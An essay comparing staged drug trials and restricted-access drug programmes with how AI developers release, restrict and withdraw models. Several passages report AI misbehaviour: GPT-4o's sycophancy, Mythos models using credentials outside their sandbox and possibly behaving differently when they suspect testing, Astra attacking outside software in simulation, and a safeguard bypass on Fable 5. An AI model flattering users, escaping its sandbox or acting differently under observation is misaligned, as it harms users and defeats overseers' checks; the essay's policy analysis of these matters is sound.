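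Patients who cannot walk, about half of all people with the disease, have lost access to a treatment that might have helped them. By April 2026 Sarepta Therapeutics had begun giving Elevidys to the first of about 25 such patients together with sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system and may protect the liver. If Elevidys alone kills one in 50 such patients and sirolimus does nothing, there is still a 60% chance that none of the 25 will die. The trial can still be informative if it measures milder liver damage, which is more common.

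Elevidys is given as a single infusion, so a patient who has received it can't stop taking it. The halt in July could protect only patients who had not yet been treated, which is why it mattered that the deaths came to light while many were still waiting.

### Three economic models of learning

Three economic models differ on when moving in small steps is worth the delay, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

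*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone at once or try it on a small group before deciding whether to release it more widely. More novel algorithms have less certain effects. Each person's use of the algorithm may also harm everyone else, and the developer counts only its own share of that harm.

Suppose a million people would each gain $100 from using the algorithm. Immediate release is best for society only if each user imposes an expected cost of less than a hundredth of a cent on each other person, since a million people bear that cost. The developer can charge each user the full $100, so it will release the algorithm immediately as long as its own share of the expected cost per user is below $100. If the total expected cost per user is above $100 but the developer's share is below $100, the developer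 skips a test that society would want.

Testing first can also justify more ambitious products. In one numerical example, a planner would choose an innovation level of 0.16 if forced to release to everyone at once and 10.7 if able to test first. An unregulated developer would choose 0.6. The example assumes that a test reveals everything. At 10.7, the planner would have to scrap the algorithm nine times out of ten.

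Making developers pay for all the harm they cause would solve the problem in this model if everyone agreed on the risks. However, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose an algorithm earns $100 million and has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but if the law caps payments at the company's revenue, the company expects to pay only $1 million and releases the algorithm. A regulator could tax the expected harm in advance. But when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, the correct tax depends on what they really believe, and they would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

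Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour mandatory testing followed by a regulator's decision, and they note the parallel with medicines. Even then, developers would build riskier algorithms than society would choose, because they don't bear the harm that approved algorithms can do to other people.

The main model assumes that a tiny test is as informative as a large one. An appendix instead sets the chance of learning anything at (n/k)^a, where n is the number of people in the test, k is the number needed to be certain of the answer, and a measures how badly small tests perform. If k is a million and a is 2, a test on 10,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing anything. If a is 0.5, the chance is 10%. When a is above 1, the developer gains nothing from small steps and does best with either no test or one large enough to settle the question.

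Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn simply by waiting. A new technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt it when the extra output this year is larger than

(chance of disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (total future loss if stuck).

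In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming at all starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After t years without one, the chance falls to

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Industries with little potential for harm should adopt first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

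In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it does grows along with its abilities. In the most dangerous industry, being stuck with the technology causes a loss of four times annual output every year, after subtracting what the technology produces. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, the total loss is 4 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 286 years of current output, for a technology that improves by 2.6% a year. For one that improves by 3.8% a year, it is 4 / (0.04 − 0.038), or 2,000 years of current output.

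That second figure is so large because the growth rate nearly equals the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6%, the same formula gives full adoption after roughly 31 years for the slower technology and 24 for the faster one, so the surprising result disappears. The argument for gradual adoption still holds, but the example is a poor guide to how many years to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes in the wrong order across industries, since a dangerous use can be very profitable. A uniform tax slows adoption in every industry but doesn't change the order. They suggest letting low-risk industries use the technology freely while banning it in high-risk ones until a set date.

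In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that people discover harm only by using the technology and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful system does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, using the system would be worthwhile only if its chance of being harmful were below 25%.

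With learning, and if people can stop using the system, the expected value of full use is

(1 − 4p) + 0.9(1 − p).

The second part includes no damage because full use reveals a harmful system in time to withdraw it. The total is positive when p is below about 39%. At 35%, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second, so it should use the system widely to learn whether it is harmful.

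If nobody can stop using it, the answer at 35% is not to start. At 20%, the best first step is about 70% of full use, which keeps some people out of harm's way in case the news is bad. (Gans's January 2024 draft has slips in some of its formulas. These figures follow from the payoffs it sets out.)

| Model | How people learn of harm | Can they stop using the technology? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
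| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a small test | Yes | Test first unless the uncertainty is low |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting, whether or not anyone uses it | Not always | Adopt slowly, with the most dangerous uses last |
| Gans | From use, and faster with more use | Yes | Use it widely, unless harm is very likely |
| Gans | From use, and faster with more use | No | Start with partial use, or none if harm is likely |

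Each assumption suits some harms better than others. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model can write an attack on a web browser. Gans argues that laboratory tests are less reliable when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour, such as whether students stop trying once a chatbot can write their essays. Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, but of something hard to reverse. Both can be right, in which case the best policy is an early trial in a few schools. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommended small experiments of this kind while it is still possible to limit the damage.

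### GPT-2 and frequent releases

The first well-known staged release in AI was OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2, announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

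OpenAI used those nine months to work with outside researchers. One group found that readers rated the full model's invented news stories only slightly more credible than those of the version released before it. Another showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In November, the company reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

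Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity and prevented others from checking its work. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, which had taken about $50,000 worth of computing to train. The delay could therefore prevent misuse only until someone else rebuilt the model. It still gave people some time to prepare, and they lost little by waiting because GPT-2 was not very useful.

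OpenAI later relied on the iterative deployment that Altman defended in the Senate, with frequent releases through its own service. The company argued that it could not predict every way people would abuse a model, and it had some evidence for this. With GPT-3, it had worried mainly about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI learned of this misuse after release, as in Gans's model, and could close the accounts responsible.

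However, these releases improve ability in small steps but often expose a huge number of people at once. A drug company gives the same drug to 50 people, then 300, then 3,000. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, a record at the time. A slightly better model released to everyone on the same day skips the stages that protect people in a drug trial, even if the previous model was safe. Developers do release some models to a small group first, as with Claude Mythos, but usually because they already believe the model is dangerous.

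### Two withdrawals

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains what went wrong. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. The update passed the usual automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the favourable results.

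OpenAI's small-scale stage failed because it measured how much users liked the answers. A drug trial that recorded only patients' satisfaction would probably make a pleasant but addictive drug look excellent. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block future launches, even without figures to prove them.

The US government prompted the second withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's first response,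 in which it complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same code. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the company objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and said that under that standard nobody could release a new model.

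If Anthropic is right about the other models, the bypass added very little risk, and the suspension deprived many people of a useful product for little gain in safety. Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, but outsiders can check it because most of those models are publicly available. The government also had to act before it knew how far the bypass went, and a gap found within three days of launch might have been the first of many.

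The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, after about 18 days, and public access returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those instead.

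As with Elevidys, a more limited fix replaced a general halt. The FDA could restrict the treatment to patients who can walk, but Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners and had to stop serving everyone. Both AI withdrawals also did fairly little harm because users could switch to an older model. A boy with Duchenne who loses access to Elevidys may have no comparable treatment.

Large drug trials usually have an independent committee that can recommend stopping, under rules agreed before the trial begins. Anthropic says that AI has no agreed standard for when a bypass of a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find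 it. Agreeing on such a scale before the next emergency would help, although companies that sell models would be writing the rules for withdrawing them.

### When stages protect people

A staged release protects people from a harm only if the harm shows up in a small group, appears before the next expansion, and stops when the maker withdraws the product. The clots from the AstraZeneca vaccine were too rare to appear in any ordinary trial. Malicious users who would build a weapon with an AI model are probably rarer still, and they are unlikely to be among vetted testers, so even a long and uneventful early stage provides little evidence about that risk.

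The speed of expansion matters as much as its size. If the number of users doubles every month and a harm takes six months to appear, 64 times as many people have been exposed by the time the first users fall ill. Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women for about thirty years before researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in their daughters. No practical schedule of stages would have caught this harm. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, but if chatbots slowly make people lonelier or worse at their jobs, a developer that replaces its models every few months won't learn this from any single release.

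Withdrawal has limits even when the maker controls the product. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but an attacker who had already used it to find a flaw would still know about the flaw.

With open weights, the maker can't stop further use because it can't find or delete downloaded copies. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passes through systems it controls. Someone running a downloaded model can leave such a classifier out, and researchers have removed much of a model's refusal training for a few hundred dollars. Releasing a safer version later helps only those who choose to install it.

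Restricting published weights to a chosen group is also very hard. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download. In Gans's irreversible case, the best response to a moderate risk was partial use, but a company that publishes weights can't count on keeping use partial.

The stages therefore have to come before publication. A company can release smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or offer the model through its own service for some months and publish the weights only if nothing serious goes wrong. But from that trial period the company learns only how people use the model with its safeguards in place, and some people will remove them after publication. Before it decides whether to publish, the company also needs to have testers remove the safeguards and try to retrain the model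 to be dangerous.

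## Restricted access

Some products do more good than harm only when used by certain people or with certain precautions. Under restricted access, the maker supplies the product either to vetted people only or to everyone under set conditions. AI developers often call this trusted access.

### How a REMS works

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug with a serious known risk. The drug's maker designs and runs the programme, and the FDA has to approve it. The mildest programmes only send information to doctors and patients. The strictest contain one or more of six "elements to assure safe use", which PDR's *REMS Summary of Terms* lists:

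- special training or certification for prescribers
- certification for pharmacies and other dispensers
- use of the drug only in certain places, such as hospitals
- proof of safe conditions, such as a test result, before each supply
- monitoring of patients
- a registry in which every patient must enrol

About 75 programmes were running in late 2014, and 39 of them had elements of this kind, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a guide for family doctors.

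Thalidomide shows how the elements fit together. Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market, but it entered that market in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against a bone marrow cancer. A certified doctor explains the risk and enrols the patient. A woman who could become pregnant must use contraception and have a negative pregnancy test before each prescription. A certified pharmacy checks that the prescription is authorised and dispenses at most 28 days' supply, with no refills. The pharmacy should notice if the doctor forgets the test, and the supply limit means the patient will run out of pills within a month even if everyone misses it.

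Healio (2017) reported complaints that restricted-access programmes burden busy doctors and delay treatment. There is surprisingly little evidence on how much safer they make patients. Some drug companies also used the programmes for commercial advantage, refusing to sell samples to makers of cheaper generic copies on the grounds that the safety rules forbade it. In 2019 Congress gave the generic makers a right to sue.

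### Natalizumab

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerves, and patients have relapses in which they may lose sight, balance or the use of a limb. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, keeps immune cells out of the brain. In the main two-year trial, patients on the drug had 0.23 relapses a year, compared with 0.73 on a placebo, and 17% had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29%. So for every 1,000 patients treated for two years, the drug prevented about 1,000 relapses and kept about 120 people from a lasting increase in disability.

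The FDA gave natalizumab accelerated approval in November 2004, based on the first year of trial results. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two trial patients, one of whom had died, had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. PML is caused by the JC virus, which more than half of adults carry without harm unless their immune system is weakened. The companies then found a third case, a man who had taken the drug for Crohn's disease and died in 2003, and whose doctors had misdiagnosed his PML as a brain tumour.

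Investigators re-examined the records, scans and blood samples of about 3,000 trial participants and found no more cases. The three infections implied a rate of about one in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment, with a plausible range from one in 5,000 to one in 360.

The suspension of natalizumab lasted about 15 months. Over that time, 1,000 patients on a placebo would have had about 620 more relapses than 1,000 patients on natalizumab. Most patients could take an older drug instead, and if that cut relapses by a third, there would have been about 320 extra relapses. Either number is large compared with one case of PML, but patients usually recover from a relapse but not from PML.

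In March 2006 patients told the FDA's advisers that they understood the danger and wanted the drug back. The advisers unanimously recommended its return, and sales resumed that summer under a programme called TOUCH, which later became a REMS. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients must all register. Before each monthly infusion, a nurse asks about new symptoms that could be early signs of PML. The doctor re-examines the patient at three months, at six months and every six months after that, and reports any infection or death.

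By the end of February 2012, 212 of almost 100,000 patients worldwide had developed the infection, or 2.1 per 1,000. This was twice the first estimate, largely because people had been taking the drug for longer. About one in five of those infected died. But this time the company knew how many people had taken the drug and for how long, information that spontaneous reports never include, so researchers could work out who was getting the infection.

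A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus helped identify the patients at greatest risk. Every infected patient whose earlier blood sample was available had tested positive before falling ill. Among patients without antibodies, the rate was at most 0.09 per 1,000. Among those with antibodies, it was 0.56 per 1,000 during the first two years of treatment and 4.6 during the next two. For patients with antibodies who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, the rates were 1.6 and 11.1. The highest-risk group therefore faced at least 120 times the risk of the lowest-risk group.

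Natalizumab became a fairly easy choice for the about 45% of patients who test negative, although doctors repeat the test because people can catch the virus later. Patients in the highest-risk group face roughly a 1 in 90 chance of PML over two years, and many switch to another treatment. Data from the American registry later suggested that giving the drug every six weeks instead of every four removes most of the risk. The comparison was not a randomised trial, but it was possible only because the registry existed.

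### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia and is often the only drug that works for people who have not improved on others. In a trial published in 1988, 30% of such patients improved on clozapine and 4% on the standard drug. Clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in the white blood cells that fight infection. Eight patients died of this in Finland in 1975, and the maker withdrew the drug in several countries.

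The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that no patient got it without a blood test. At first, patients needed a test every week for as long as they took the drug. From 1998, they needed one only every two weeks after the first six months, which cut the first year's total from 52 to about 39. From 2005, they needed only one a month after the first year. The results went into a database that pharmacists checked before dispensing the drug (Powers Health, 2025).

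The rule probably saved lives early on. From 1990 to 1995, the manufacturer's registry covered 99,502 American patients, of whom 382 developed the most severe form of neutropenia and 12 died. Based on earlier experience, the company had expected 995 cases and 149 deaths without the tests. If that estimate was right, the tests prevented 137 deaths.

Doctors were prescribing clozapine to few of the people it could help. Among American Medicaid patients whose records suggested that other drugs had failed, it made up only 5.5% of new antipsychotic prescriptions. The blood-testing programme does not fully explain this, because use varied widely between American counties under the same rules, and clozapine has other unpleasant side effects. Patients and carers told the FDA's advisers in November 2024 that the programme could hinder treatment. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine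 REMS* (2025) reported that the advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme.

The REMS formally ended on 13 June 2025, so pharmacists no longer have to refuse the drug because a form is missing. After examining 20 years of data, including health records from its Sentinel system, the FDA judged that a warning on the label was enough because far more doctors now knew about the danger (FDA, 2025). The drug itself is no safer than before. The risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never disappears, and the agency still recommends the same blood tests.

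The tests may have prevented 137 deaths among those early patients, but the benefit of the REMS includes only deaths prevented by tests that doctors would not have ordered without it. Suppose that by 2025 this was a tenth of the total benefit, or about 14 deaths prevented per 100,000 patients. If clozapine prevents one suicide for every 500 people treated, the programme would do more harm than good if it kept more than about 7,000 people from the drug for every 100,000 who got it. Both the tenth and the one in 500 are guesses. The evidence that the programme kept patients from the drug comes mainly from testimony and low prescribing figures, and nobody has counted how many went without it because of the REMS alone.

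### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model to search their own programs and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic chose the participants and promised them up to $100 million of free use.

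Three weeks later, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was concerned about security, since access might leak from any new participant, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

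The government had no licensing power over the decision, and the objection did not last long. On 2 June, after further talks with officials, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It declined to name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that they included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, the export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, which showed that the government could also stop access outright.

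With the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic began restricting access to looser safeguards instead of to the model itself. Each pair is one model, released to the public as Fable with strict safeguards and to approved customers as Mythos with looser ones. The first pair came out in June, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 blocks simulated attacks on computer systems, the writing of code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

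Filters meant to stop dangerous requests can also block a hospital biologist with a harmless question. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong. If so, over half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic had about two months of use and its own tests to go on, while the FDA had two decades of patient data when it relaxed the clozapine rules.

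### OpenAI's programmes and the current terms

OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for drug discovery and other life-science research, in much the same way. It offers the model to organisations it has approved, and expects them to supervise the research and control which staff can use the model. Everyone else has to use the company's general models, with their usual limits on dangerous biology.

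OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted its strongest cyber functions, because it had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. The public version refuses advanced work of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), access to these functions goes first to a small group of "alpha testers" and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a defensive programme.

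Anthropic has published much more detailed rules. Since October, its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, which appear below beside OpenAI's two programmes.

| Programme | Who can get in | Who decides | What the public does not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, software maintainers and individual researchers who prove their identity | Anthropic, usually within two days | Analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real, with fewer blocks |
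| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Up to 75 people in an organisation that tests security by attacking it | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks | Writing exploits and running authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Up to 25 people in a team that tests systems such as power grids or bank transfers | Anthropic together with the US government | The most dangerous techniques |
| OpenAI, Astra's full cyber functions | A few alpha testers, then Daybreak Blue members | OpenAI | Advanced cybersecurity work |
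| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | OpenAI | The specialised biology model |

Anthropic's requirements resemble those for certifying a pharmacy. An applicant for the Red Team tier must attest to background checks and secure devices, and provide evidence such as a testing accreditation. Work for outside clients needs separate approval. Even in the top tier, Anthropic forbids extortion and attacks that would destroy data on a large scale.

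By default, Anthropic stores what customers send to Mythos for 30 days, though some customers are exempt. Software looks for signs of misuse, and staff may review what it flags. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. Astra also refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

The public version needs strong filters because people will try to use its restricted functions. When OpenAI tested Astra with tricks designed to obtain forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It therefore failed to refuse about one attempt in 12. If the separate classifiers miss one in 20 of those, about one attempt in 235 succeeds, so the developer has to close attackers' accounts before they make many attempts.

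### Whom the restriction protects

A patient on natalizumab bears the risk and gets the benefit, so they have good reason to tell the nurse about a new symptom. Most REMS programmes rely on this shared interest in the patient's safety. Restricted access to AI models, by contrast, mostly protects other people from the user. A hacker who wants to attack a hospital has an incentive to lie on the application form, and the hospital is not a party to the access agreement.

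Some drugs are exceptions. The thalidomide programme protects a fetus, but a woman taking the drug is normally as keen as her doctor to avoid harming a child. Opioid programmes are closer to AI, because some patients exaggerate their pain to get pills and some sell them.

Vetting is much harder than a blood test because people can deliberately hide the risk they pose. Researchers could measure how well the blood test separated safe patients from endangered ones, but no AI company has published a comparable figure for its vetting, and one would be hard to produce. Anthropic can check that a testing firm exists and that its staff hold certificates, but a spy or a disgruntled employee may hold the same certificates.

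The risk of misuse depends on the number of people with access as well as the number of organisations. Suppose, hypothetically, that one vetted person in 10,000 would misuse the model. If 200 organisations each admit 25 people, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 would misuse it is 39%. If each organisation admits 75 people, the chance is 78%. This explains why Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and why a list of reputable companies is only partly reassuring.

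Vetting users also does not stop a model from acting without permission, and reducing the filters for trusted users may make that problem worse. In a simulation with the cyber filters switched off, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack outside software projects. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios and recorded how often a model used credentials or files from outside its assigned space. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and it may behave differently when it does not suspect this.

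Another difference is who makes the rules. The FDA publishes the conditions of a REMS and takes advice in public, as it did before ending the clozapine REMS. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and an applicant it turns down can only apply again. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to the people they vet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a reason to admit more customers, and perhaps to advertise how dangerous its model is.

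### What defenders gain, and who is left out

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers have since fixed the flaw, which let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of scanning with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs.

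Finding a flaw doesn't protect users, though, until someone fixes it and they install the fix. In its May *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, Anthropic said that checking and repairing flaws had become the slow part. If so, admitting people who can repair widely used software would help much more than admitting another 70 companies that only search for flaws. Anthropic's June expansion did include many organisations whose code others depend on. Repair doesn't always require the restricted model. CyberScoop reports that customers using Claude Security, then based on the publicly available Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

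People outside the programme also benefit when a partner fixes software they use. A clinic in Malawi that runs Firefox gets the same repaired browser as an American bank. But probably nobody with access to Mythos will ever check the clinic's own patient database. A published fix can also increase the risk of attack for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, identify the flaw, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Organisations with few technical staff are more exposed because they tend to update late.

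In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time. According to tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some American organisations. The site could not confirm any access in the Emirates. A small company with honest staff may also lack the certificates and security systems that the upper tiers require.

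Both developers have tried to narrow this gap. Anthropic set aside a further $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders with few resources. Individuals with a paid account and a government identity document can now join the Defense tier. These measures make the exclusion less severe for, say, a lone researcher in Kenya. They don't help an organisation with nobody who could use the tools, and the top tier still depends on the cooperation of one government.

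### Leaks and the length of the lead

Someone who steals a password to a restricted model can use it thousands of times before anybody notices, while a lost box of natalizumab contains only a limited number of doses. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's contractors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. This kind of leak is less serious than the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, because the company can still cut off the account. Competitors can also train their own model on a restricted model's answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5 routed some distillation requests to a weaker model.

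Even without leaks, other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. On 1 September, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, which the public can use with safeguards on, also outperformed Mythos 5.1 when tested with those safeguards off, rediscovering 81.3% of a set of known flaws compared with 78.3%.

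These rivals are still closed models with filters. The lead over open-weight models matters most, because their users can remove any safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in 2025 that they were about three months behind. Both estimates concern general ability, and skill at hacking may spread faster or slower. By these estimates, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear sometime between July 2026 and April 2027.

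Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and repair 800 a month. If they have a tool three months before attackers get an equally good one, they can fix 2,400 flaws in that time. With a lead of a year they can fix 9,600, so restricted access is worth much more. Once the lead has gone, keeping honest users out prevents little harm, because criminals can use another tool. The developer should then relax the restriction, as the FDA did with clozapine when its restrictions no longer added enough safety.

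A short head start helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but developing a vaccine takes months even when things go well, and producing enough for everyone takes longer. Delaying the spread of dangerous biological knowledge by a year lowers the risk of an attack during that year, but people may be hardly better protected when it ends.

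## How AI developers decide what risk is acceptable

A developer that restricts or delays a model has judged that an open release would be too risky. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy for making such judgements, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. Older industries more often use risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They knew of no AI company with a limit that clear.

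### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The company still bases its own standards on its older *Preparedness Framework*. The newer document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It did this with Astra on 7 August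 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had the highest level of cyber ability.

OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable levels". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

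Neither standard mentions benefits. Benefits are still implicit in both, because a company that saw no benefit in a model would have no reason to accept any risk from it. But outsiders can't tell how much benefit OpenAI expects in return for the risk, or whether it would accept more risk from a more useful model.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic weighs benefits more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work, and the fourth concerns systems that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

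Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the fourth threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic loses its lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument.

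Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to. A developer is most tempted to cut corners in a close race with careless rivals, and neither commitment applies in that situation.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it would not follow. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points are reasonable, and they show that a voluntary promise can guarantee little. A drug company, by contrast, can't rewrite its approval conditions if it finds them too expensive.

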